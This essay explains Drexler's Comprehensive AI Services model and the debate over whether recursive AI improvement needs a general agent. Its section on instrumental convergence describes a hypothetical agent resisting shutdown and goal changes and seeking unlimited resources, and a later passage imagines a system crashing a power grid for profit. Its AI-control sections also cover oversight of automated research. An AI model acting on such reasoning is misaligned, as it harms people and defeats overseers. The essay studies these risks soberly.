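# Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services: recursive improvement of AI without a general agent

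## The intelligence explosion and the agent assumed to drive it

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how AI could become extremely capable without anyone building a single, general machine that pursues its own goals. Eric Drexler laid it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the model, many AI systems each do a bounded job. Some of those jobs are pieces of AI research, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Drexler argues that this loop could produce a rapid rise in AI capability, known as an intelligence explosion.

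Earlier writers had also expected an intelligence explosion, but in the best-known accounts it came from a single machine improving itself. CAIS is largely a response to those accounts and is hard to follow without knowing them.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in a 1965 paper (passage reprinted by Gizmodo). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. As Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing had come close to the idea in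 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and Good had already described the explosion in 1959, without yet using the name.

Good's definition is much stronger than his argument needs. The argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a system that was excellent at designing AI and bad at everything else would serve just as well. Good also describes the machine as designing "better machines", and nothing in the passage requires the machine to rewrite itself or to have any goals in the wider world.

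The word "unquestionably" is harder to defend, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good also warned that people might lose control of the machine unless it was "docile" enough to tell them how to keep it under control. According to Drexler, later writers assumed that a single self-transforming agent would drive the explosion, and this assumption led them to expand Good's remark about docility into a literature on AI risk.

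### Bostrom's self-improving agent

In that literature, the machine that designs better machines became one that designs a better version of itself. *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that shares its title with a later book, described a "seed AI", a fairly advanced, easily modified system that uses its intelligence to create a smarter version of itself. The smarter version does the same, each round is quicker than the last, and within weeks or even hours the result is a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant field.

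Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, added a simple model of how fast this might go. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarizes the chapter. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how strongly the system resists improvement ("recalcitrance"). In symbols:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Whether an explosion occurs depends on how $O$ and $R$ change as $I$ rises. While people do nearly all the work, $O$ does not depend on $I$, and if $R$ is constant, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work accounts for most of its further improvement. Past that point, $O$ grows with $I$. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ is constant, growth is exponential. If $O$ is proportional to $I$ and $R$ is inversely proportional to it, $dI/dt$ is proportional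 to $I^2$, and $I$ becomes infinite in finite time. But if $O$ and $R$ both rise in proportion to $I$, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again.

The speed of the transition therefore depends heavily on how $R$ behaves and when crossover comes. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall, because an AI near human level could read everything people have written and run on much more hardware. He judged that the passage from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though decades or longer remained possible.

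The summary's writer was not convinced, and gave an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its employees search the web for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, about 0.5% of their working time, so the company saves 0.05% of its labor and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is a weak feedback loop. If Google also drove its employees' cars, fed them and organized their thoughts, and made all of these services 10% better at once, the feedback would start to matter.

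The Google example is about speed, but it also bears on agents, because Google's products feed back into the company's own work without any one of them rewriting itself. The post also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked why the explosion argument would not apply equally to other tools that help improve tools.

Speed alone does not make a machine dangerous, so the literature relied on a separate argument about what a system with a goal has reason to do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. This argument also linked the agent to the intelligence explosion, because it implied that having a goal gives a system a reason to become smarter.

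Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the point under the name "instrumental convergence". Some intermediate aims raise the chances of achieving almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to share them. People now call these aims convergent instrumental goals. Take a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi:

- It can calculate more digits in the future if it still exists then, so it has a reason to resist shutdown.
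- It will go on calculating only if it keeps its present goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.
- More intelligence, better technology and more computers all mean more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them without limit.

None of this requires malice or any interest in survival for its own sake. Good behavior early on would also prove little. Bostrom points out that the machine might cooperate with people only until it expects to produce more digits without them.

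Bostrom attached conditions to these claims, and Drexler's position depends on those conditions. The argument about survival applies to an agent whose goal concerns the future. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent has the clearest reason to seek unlimited resources when it has no serious rivals and has the technology to gather them easily.

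A modest goal alone is not enough to avoid the problem, though. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. If continuing has no downside for it, the agent could keep acquiring resources to check, again and again, that there are 32. A limit on the time and resources it may use would stop it.

Philosophers still disagree about how strong instrumental convergence is. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires and concluded that nobody should give better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival or acquisition of resources. One objection is that these models leave out the most important actions, those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later.

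### Karnofsky's tool AI

All of this is about systems that have goals and act on them. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a very capable AI should be that kind of system. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on giving a powerful AI agent benevolent goals. The post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part of his critique.

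Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which is much better than its users at planning routes. It considers several routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Then it stops. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick anybody. Karnofsky called this a tool, and put the difference between a tool and an agent in terms of their instructions:

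- **Tool:** calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. Then show the user that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.
- **Agent:** calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the existing data. Then carry out that action.

The intelligence lies in the first step, which is the same in both. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can keep the calculation and leave the execution to people. Karnofsky thought most or all modern software has this separation. He suspected that it also holds for intelligence in general, but said he was not very confident about that.

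The possibility of self-improvement did not change Karnofsky's mind, because he thought a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that runs for a set number of rounds, ends, and yields a better tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself in the relevant way would already be good enough to use as a powerful tool. He objected that Omohundro had assumed the conclusion by defining an artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. The objection seems logically sound, since an argument about what goal-seeking systems will do cannot show that every capable system must be one.

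Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already answered a similar proposal by arguing that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think and what to learn. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software carries out powerful searches without being an agent.

The harder problem is that people want machines to act for them. Readers of the post pointed to autopilots, trading algorithms and driverless cars, which are useful because they act, and do so quickly. They added that anyone with a tool can easily turn it into an agent by letting it carry out its own advice. Karnofsky had granted that people might build agents in a race for power, but thought this called for security measures to stop them rather than a theory of benevolent goals. Gwern Branwen later developed the readers' objection into a full argument against tool AI in *Why Tool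 AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

### Drexler's report and its terms

Like Karnofsky, Drexler doubts that high intelligence has to come in the form of an agent. Unlike Karnofsky's tools, however, Drexler's systems may act, and driving a car is one of the report's standard examples. Drexler even counts some agents as services, provided that they are stable and keep to a task. He limits the scope of the job, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Bostrom's paperclip case lacks similar limits.

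Drexler had earlier made a similar argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Drexler's writing in the 1980s featured tiny machines that copy themselves, but Drexler later argued for "atomically precise manufacturing", in which factory-like equipment makes products that cannot reproduce. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, sees a clear parallel between these two ideas and the choice between a self-improving superintelligence and CAIS. A self-copying machine contains its own factory, just as a self-improving agent contains its own AI laboratory, and in both fields Drexler separates the factory from the product.

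The report began as a series of Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. This is why it has forty loosely connected sections that overlap a good deal and sometimes use terms inconsistently. It came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages. At the time, most of the AI services Drexler could point to each did one kind of task, such as translating text, recognizing images or playing Go.

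Most of Drexler's argument depends on a few definitions. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. An AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. His favorite example is translation, where the task ends once the system returns the translated text, however much the system knows about history or chemistry. The services become *comprehensive* when together they can do any task, including making new services.

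Bostrom described a single, general, self-modifying system that pursues goals in the world. Drexler calls this an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. He accepts that a collection of services could be as general as any agent, so the disagreement is over whether a single system has to contain all of that ability and the machinery for extending it.

End-to-end training means training one system on a whole task, instead of building it from parts designed separately. The developers of a driverless car could build one part to recognize objects, another to plan a path and a third to steer. Or they could train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, with the division of work learned during training. The second method makes it harder to see what each part of the system does. Drexler grants this, but argues that the method still fits the services model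 because even a network trained end to end is limited in scope.

Earlier writers often used the phrase "recursive improvement" for two different kinds of feedback. In recursive self-improvement, one system repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. In recursive technology improvement, better AI tools speed up the research that produces still better AI tools, without any system rewriting itself.

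## Drexler's case that automated research needs no general agent

Drexler starts from a syllogism. Suppose that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will then make it possible to automate and speed up every part of AI research.

The inference is valid, and Drexler labels the first premise a hypothesis. Someone who thinks machines will never be able to do certain human tasks can reject that premise. But anyone who already expects machines to surpass people at everything, as the classic accounts of superintelligence do, must also accept the conclusion. Drexler thought that people who dismissed an intelligence explosion often mistakenly expected it to come from an agent that could rewrite itself. He thought the absence of such an agent made them complacent,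 while researchers were already automating parts of their own work.

The syllogism doesn't rule out agents, because its conclusion would hold whether one AGI agent or a thousand narrow tools did all the research. To show that the agent is unnecessary, Drexler also has to argue that research divides into tasks that separate systems can do, that any technology able to produce a self-improving agent would speed up ordinary research first, and that an agent would by then have little to add.

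### Why the agent looks unnecessary

AI research includes jobs such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler describes these jobs as loosely coupled, which roughly means that each one depends on the results of the others but not on how they get done. A chip designer needs to know what calculations the networks will run, but doesn't need to know how to write a benchmark. Since no job requires competence in everything, a system that does one of them doesn't have to be general. Human laboratories already divide their work this way, which is decent evidence that such a division is possible. It doesn't show that machines would work best under the same division, and critics later attacked Drexler on this point.

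Drexler's claim about timing starts from the feared scenario, in which a laboratory is close to building an AI that can rewrite itself into a superintelligence. In the usual story, the system first becomes good at AI development, then uses that skill to acquire others, including the ability to take over the world. The system will also have weaker predecessors, which its developers will know how to train and use. So at some point the developers will have software that is very good at building AI but not yet good at much else. Drexler expects them to use it for the work they are already doing. They could also use it to build a sealed, self-modifying agent, but that would be one project among many.

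Drexler's argument seems right if progress is gradual. It is much weaker if a system can go from mediocre to superhuman in an afternoon, because developers would have no time to use the intermediate versions. Bostrom thought such a jump possible. Drexler answers that in any realistic scenario, highly capable systems follow less capable ones.

People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or disarming an opponent, and no single service needs every competence. Drexler argues that military and economic competition create demand for these services, and that an agent is only one way to provide them.

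Drexler thinks a single self-improving agent would be no simpler than a collection of separate services. The agent would need to contain the equivalent of a fully automated AI laboratory, along with everything the services can do and some means of coordinating it all. Combining these functions in one autonomous program would eliminate none of them, but it would take extra work and make them harder to inspect. With separate components, developers can test each part, compare rival versions and use one system to look for faults in another.

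Part of Drexler's case is true by definition. He says that "comprehensive" in CAIS means effectively the same thing as "general" in AGI, so anyone who claims that an agent could provide a service outside the collection has either misunderstood the model or rejected it. The definition doesn't establish whether the collection would do each task as cheaply, quickly or well as an agent, which depends on how the technology develops.

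### One turn of the loop

Drexler pointed to several pieces of AI research that researchers had automated by 2017. One was the design of neural networks. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, used one network, the controller, to design the building blocks, or "cells", of another:

1. The controller assembles a cell by making a series of choices. It picks two inputs, picks an operation to apply to each from a list of 13, and picks a way to combine the results. It does this five times for each cell.
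2. A program builds a network out of copies of the cell, trains it on a small collection of images, and measures its accuracy on images that it has not seen.
3. The accuracy serves as a reward signal that adjusts the controller, so that it becomes more likely to produce good designs.

The search ran for four days on 500 graphics processors. The researchers then stacked more copies of the best cell into a larger network and trained it from scratch on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of images. The network classified 82.7% of the test images correctly, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human-designed network, and needed 28% less computation.

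Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same method to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's internal weights during training. Here the controller wrote short formulas out of standard mathematical ingredients. Each formula trained a small network for a few minutes, and the resulting accuracy was the reward. One of the rules that came out of the search, PowerSign, changes each weight by a step of

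$$\lambda \, e^{\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\operatorname{sign}(m)}\, g$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the gradient (how the network's error currently changes with that weight) and $m$ is a running average of recent gradients. When $g$ and $m$ have the same sign, the exponent is 1 and the step is about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise be. When the signs differ, the exponent is −1 and the step shrinks by the same factor. In other words, the rule speeds up when the latest evidence agrees with the recent trend and slows down when it doesn't.

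Bello and colleagues then used a version of PowerSign to train a small network built from the cells that the architecture search had found, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.5% to 73.9%. A training rule found by one machine search had improved a network designed by another, though the gain was small. PowerSign also improved a Google translation system, but it did worse than Adam, a popular hand-designed optimizer, on a test of language modeling.

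Drexler's other example concerned hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers otherwise choose largely by trial and error. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained a population of models at once and tuned their settings during training. The method finds a schedule of changing settings, whereas researchers had usually looked for one fixed set.

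No system in these examples edits itself. The architecture controller designs other networks, and the optimizer controller writes rules for training other networks. Bello and colleagues trained their own controller with Adam. To make the process recursive, someone could use PowerSign to train the next controller, which might then find a better rule. The old controller would still be stored unchanged, so the researchers could compare the two and go back to the old one if they preferred.

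One could object that the laboratory as a whole is improving itself. Drexler grants that it may be natural to call the process self-modification if new code automatically replaces the old and it is convenient to treat the replacement as happening inside the system. But he expects a different arrangement to work better in many cases, in which a central developer pools data from many copies of a system, builds an upgrade, and tests it before releasing it. The testing between versions makes this safer than an agent rewriting itself, and I doubt it would be much safer if the laboratory stopped testing.

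### A service that makes services

All of these programs are narrow, and adding more would still leave some tasks that no program could do. Drexler therefore counts developing new services as a service itself.

A customs office might want to process handwritten forms in a script that no existing system can read. One service would interpret the request and ask the office which mistakes matter most. Another would propose a design, perhaps adapted from a system that reads a similar script. Other services would gather examples, then train and test the new system. Once it was in use, others would watch for errors and produce upgrades. The collection of services could then read the script, even though the services that built the new system had not changed.

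Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a second layer of systems that can learn a new task on demand. Behind those are research systems, which cover much more of the space but take longer and cost more. He suggests matching requests with services by representing both as lists of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar lists. Online shops already use this technique to match customers with products.

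This counts as general intelligence only if ability can come from outside the system that uses it. Drexler defends that idea by separating learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. Human brains combine the two, but in software the development services can do the learning while the finished products perform their tasks.

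Developing services on demand causes a delay the first time anyone asks for something new. The customs office can probably wait a week for its reader, but a rescue robot in a collapsing building can't wait for someone to develop a new skill. A harder problem is that services that can jointly develop any other service must be extremely capable as a group, and something has to coordinate them. Drexler treats coordination as one more service, made up of narrower ones, but it is the job that looks most like a general agent's work.

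### How much partial automation can do

Drexler calls the process "asymptotically recursive", meaning that automation gets closer and closer to covering all of AI research. In 2019 it was still far from doing so. He expected fundamental innovations, and the choice of what to search through, to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

The architecture search shows how much that insight could matter. People had fixed the network's overall layout and listed the operations the search could choose from. When Zoph and colleagues replaced the trained controller with random choices from the same options, the results were only slightly worse, which they took as a sign that the options were well chosen. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who set up the search.

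Drexler still thought that automating narrow searches could greatly accelerate research, because people could build and test their ideas sooner. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives a sense of how far this can go. If $p$ is the share of the work that is automated, measured by the time it used to take, and that share now runs $k$ times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

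Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and work that accounts for 90 of them is automated. If the automated part runs ten times as fast, it takes 9 days. The human part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. If the automated part runs a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would still take 10 days.

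| Share automated | Speed-up if that share runs 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, but it is the limit when 90% of the work is automated. Even if better tools kept producing better tools, the pace of research would hardly change, because human tasks would take up nearly all the remaining time. Automating half of the remaining human work would raise the limit from tenfold to twentyfold. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on the last few human tasks, which may well be the ones Drexler expected to stay human the longest.

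The formula assumes a fixed mix of work. If experiments were almost free, researchers would run far more of them and might get by with less insight, which would make the true speed-up larger than the formula gives. On the other hand, some delays have nothing to do with people. A search that needs 500 processors for four days takes just as long with no human involved, unless someone supplies more computing power or a more efficient method.

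### Keeping people outside the loop

Amdahl's law also shows why competition might make automated research dangerous. Once most of the work is automated, people are the main source of delay, so a laboratory in a race has a reason to remove them, even though they may also be the main source of safety. Drexler responds that people can be involved in research in three ways, only one of which slows it down.

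Participation means doing a step of the research, so the next step has to wait for a person to finish. Guidance means setting goals and judging results, for instance by reporting how well new components work in practice, so that resources go to the more promising lines of work. Monitoring means watching how information flows, where computing power goes and what finished components can do, and intervening if something looks dangerous. Drexler places guidance and monitoring outside the research loop, so a laboratory could give up participation entirely and keep both. For example, researchers could change an automated system's goal or look into an odd use of computing power while the system continued to test network designs.

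Drexler limits this argument to basic research, meaning work on things like algorithms, training methods and components, because he thinks such work need not affect the outside world directly. Product developers, by contrast, have to find out what people want, so human involvement is part of their job and doesn't count as a delay.

Monitoring is not completely separate from the research loop. It adds no delay as long as nobody has to act on what it finds. But if a safety check can stop a component from entering the next round of research, the loop has to wait for the check, and the person doing it is in effect part of the loop. If the check can't stop the component, the warning may arrive after several further rounds have built on it. Drexler leaves open what kinds of misbehavior people should look for and how they should intervene. He also relies on research systems having no direct effect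 on the world, but that depends on how a laboratory sets them up. A program that does basic research with an open internet connection could cause harm long before anyone turned its results into a product.

### Drexler's concessions

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and he doesn't claim that services are safe by nature. He describes AGI as a possible branch off the path to comprehensive services. The services would even make AGI easier to build, since a collection that can build any AI system can presumably build a dangerous agent.

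He also thinks that someone probably will build AGI unless others prevent it, because so many people want to realize the dream. This is compatible, if awkwardly, with his claim that agents offer no compelling value, since people can build things they have no practical need for. Together, the two claims make the model a forecast that highly capable services will come first. By the time anyone builds an AGI agent, the world can use those services to defend itself and to work on the problem of control. In a set of workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The prescriptive part matters because the defenses will exist only if people choose to build them.

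Drexler most blurs his distinction when he concedes that several services, each with a bounded job, might together behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. People might also give a system an open-ended goal on purpose. Drexler imagines a system trained by reward that has full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Without rewriting itself, the system could bet that a company's share price will fall, and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

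Drexler expected unwanted behavior to be easier to prevent in a system made of stable parts than in an agent that keeps changing itself. But he said the conditions for avoiding it needed further study, both by engineers working on how to keep combined services stable and by agent researchers who could describe the early signs of agent-like behavior.

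## The case that general agents would win, and Drexler's replies

Drexler thought people might build AGI agents out of ambition, without much practical need for them. His critics thought the need was real, because a general agent would do many jobs better than a collection of services. They therefore expected competition to favor agents even if nobody had an ambition to build one.

### Gwern's case against tools

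Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, made a broad version of this case in 2016, before Drexler's report came out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to Karnofsky's idea of a tool AI, which would compute answers and leave every action to people. Gwern thinks agents would be both cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

One argument for general agents is that waiting for human approval limits how fast a system can act, an application of Amdahl's law. If approval takes half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, better software can at most double the speed, and a rival that drops the approval doesn't have this limit. The person giving approval may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly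 picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human role shrank to preparing openings.

Customers add to the pressure to use agents, because they want results more than advice. A driver, for example, would rather be driven than get excellent directions. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

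Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each experiment shows only whether the material melts at one temperature. If the temperatures are random, the program needs roughly $1/\varepsilon$ experiments to get within $\varepsilon$ of the answer. If it can choose them, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the midpoint, so it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is about 10 experiments instead of about 1,000.

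Some tasks are nearly impossible to learn without this freedom. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program that only studied them would have no success to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try a slightly better one. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first learned to predict human moves and then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play took it into positions that never appeared in the human games.

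Gwern admits that agents are harder to build, may need more data in some respects, and can need far more computing power to train. But he claims that they end up better, and that their advantage probably grows as hardware improves and datasets get larger.

### The short proof

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except report answers, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. So where actions don't help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. If $T$ is the set of strategies open to a tool, $A$ is the larger set open to an agent, and $V$ measures performance on the task, then

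$$\max_{\pi \in A} V(\pi) \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in T} V(\pi)$$

This is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a laboratory has to choose between the agent and the tool it can actually train. For example, a program that reads medical scans and can also order further tests has to learn when a test is a waste of money. With data from only a few hundred patients, it might learn this badly and do worse overall than a program that only reads scans. Gwern rules this out by explicitly assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough future to benefit from its exploration.

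The inequality also allows for a tie, and Gwern notes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. $V$ also excludes any harm an agent might do unless someone adds it. The proof gives a reason to expect agents to win eventually on raw performance, but it doesn't show how long that would take or whether the extra performance would be worth the downsides.

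### Where Gwern's arguments reach Drexler

Gwern later listed Drexler's report among the essay's further reading and described it as arguing that "narrow-domain tool AI will nevertheless win out economically". This description is only partly right, because Drexler's services are narrow but need not be tools. For example, a program that makes its own trades, with a fixed budget and closing time, would count as a service.

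Some of Gwern's evidence for the argument about intelligence also fits Drexler's model. It includes machine searches for network designs and training rules, which Drexler cites as examples of automated research without a general agent. In those searches, one system chooses the experiments that improve another. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report in January 2019, made this point when a reader brought up Gwern's essay. Separate services can improve cognition, so the collection can keep getting smarter without containing a classic AGI agent. Shah still sided with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

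The argument about cost is stronger, because Drexler wants people to keep making the big decisions. He concedes that AI will take over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles, where speed matters most. But he argues that people can keep making strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed there, and any system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick by gut feeling from a short list of good plans. People in power also tend to want to keep it, which gives them a reason not to hand these decisions to AI.

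In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, expects companies to replace people in strategy too, because AI will be more efficient. A chief executive who can't improve on one AI's plans, or on another AI's execution of them, has no reason to stay. The company may then merge its systems into one and give it an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing, writes that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

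Shah was less worried about losing control of strategy. He expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions, much as he follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. Ngo replied that such a person would be more like a board of directors than a chief executive, because the AI would run the company and the human would only be ready to stop it. Shah thought people have a good deal of control over today's chief executives. But a board can hire someone who understands the business as well as the executive does, while people overseeing an AI would need other AI systems for that.

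### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo's main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler replies that optimization narrows a powerful service's behavior when its task has limits. A system under pressure to do one job quickly and with few resources has, in his words, "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah compared this to vehicle design, where optimizing for speed produces a racecar and optimizing for carrying passengers produces a bus, but neither produces a vehicle that is good at everything. His reservation was that Drexler relies on developers being able to stop a system's training before they put it to use, while a system with memory and the ability to plan may keep learning in a different way. If its plan required knowledge of genetics, it could read textbooks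 until the plan was likely to work, and its operators might see nothing wrong until then.

On weak services, Ngo thinks many complex tasks don't divide neatly. His example is writing his critique, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from essays and conversations, drew on much of what he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services could divide the job of understanding a big idea, or how one service that understood the idea would work with another that wrote the essay.

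Ngo objects only to dividing intelligence into parts that people have to specify, or at least understand, because he thinks people aren't smart enough to find the best way to divide up thought. If Drexler drops that requirement, the word "service" becomes so broad that each lobe of the human brain would qualify, and a collection of lobes can be dangerous in all the usual ways.

Drexler replies that every large human project divides knowledge and labor. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers and financial managers, and would gain little from merging their daily work. He adds that AI systems divide labor even on tasks that look indivisible. In one translation system, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. During training, these "experts" came to specialize in different aspects of language.

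The translation example supports Ngo's case at least as much as Drexler's. The division of labor was real, but it emerged during training, inside one system, and nobody designed or named the specialties. Ngo predicted that something close to this would outcompete parts that people understand. The company example is better for Drexler, since people can see and check the boundaries between chemistry and finance. Ngo's essay probably falls between the two, because an editor, a fact-checker and a research assistant can all help with a critique, but somebody still has to understand the argument.

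Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services needed the same abilities, one system would be more efficient, especially if it could pick up new tasks as fast as people do, without retraining. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service. Drexler sees shared abilities as another reason to keep systems separate. For example, a system trained only on roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds. A driving system might therefore do better to consult a separate model of human behavior. This reply covers sharing knowledge but not learning new tasks quickly. Shah said he had no good understanding of how people quickly do well in a new field, and he thought the classic worries about AGI agents were about that ability.

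Even if every service is safe, something has to combine them, which Ngo calls the overseer. To handle arbitrary new tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, great skill at planning, and perhaps unlimited time to carry out and monitor its plans. If it also had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve it, and would then be the kind of long-term planner that the bounds were supposed to prevent.

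Ngo guessed that Drexler would break the overseer itself into bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same argument. Drexler's report does something similar for medical research, dividing its management into jobs such as comparing proposals, allocating money and describing the likely consequences for patients. People oversee the results, as the law often already requires. Shah added that people could watch which services the overseer called on and limit the information each one received. The objection about the overseer therefore depends on whether planning can be divided up without making it much worse, which Ngo and Shah agreed was the crux.

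### Shah's bet on end-to-end training

Shah had a more empirical reason to doubt that services would stay competitive. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had switched from systems built from separate parts to end-to-end training, and the results had improved. Robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected services to come before AGI because structured systems need less computing power. But once someone could build a single general agent, he expected it to do better than services at most tasks.

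Drexler replied by email, and Shah published edited parts of the exchange with his permission. Drexler thought agents seemed more integrated and efficient only because people picture an agent as an opaque box and overlook the machinery inside. Whatever lets skills work together inside the box should work just as well between separate services. For instance, services could pass each other learned numerical representations instead of plain text, and developers could train services jointly for common tasks.

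Drexler also expected direct links between distant skills to be sparse. Knowing ancient Greek is little help with celestial mechanics or traffic planning, and he thought this was due to the tasks themselves, so it would hold for machines as well as people. Shah suspected that it reflected the limits of human minds, but said he didn't know how to argue the point further. One reader suggested testing the idea by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays a Mario game to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections.

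Drexler may be right about direct links between skills but still wrong about the larger question. Greek and celestial mechanics have little to do with each other, but a student of either needs to read, reason and notice mistakes. Ngo's point is about these shared abilities, which could benefit a single system even if its specialized skills never interacted. The Mario experiment would not reveal this benefit either, unless the two networks were large enough to have anything general to share.

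Shah argued that joint training also has a drawback, because the more closely developers integrate services, the harder it becomes to tell what each one knows or to notice when something is going wrong. Drexler's services could then match the performance of a single system only by giving up some of the transparency that made them attractive. But Shah claimed an advantage for end-to-end systems only on the kind of data they were trained on, and agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations. A company that wants a reliable product could value that more than a higher score on a familiar test.

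Two years later Shah refined his view. With little data, little computing power and a small model, the structured system usually wins. With enough of all three, the end-to-end system overtakes it, and harder tasks need more. In symbols that Shah didn't use, let $R^*(d)$ be the resources at which the end-to-end system overtakes the structured one on a task of difficulty $d$, with $R^*$ rising as $d$ rises. If developers currently have resources $R$, end-to-end systems are better at every task for which

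$$R^*(d) < R$$

and structured systems are better at the harder ones. As $R$ grows, end-to-end systems take over more tasks, while developers find still harder tasks that only a structured system can do. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached human level and a little beyond, and made no prediction after that.

This argument is more favorable to Drexler's view than Shah's original dissent. If the hardest parts of AI research are among the hardest tasks of all, structured collections of systems would automate them first. Single systems would serve as larger and more capable parts of these collections, and would later replace them. Better AI would keep speeding up research throughout, though people would understand less and less of what happened inside each part.

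### Dai's instant agent

Drexler hopes for a period of "unopposed preparation", in which people have superintelligent services but nobody has a superintelligent agent. They could use that time to prepare for a hostile agent by running mock attacks, strengthening their defenses and setting up surveillance. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, couldn't see why there would be such a period. He objected that as soon as the services existed, someone could connect a few of them into an agent or use them to design one.

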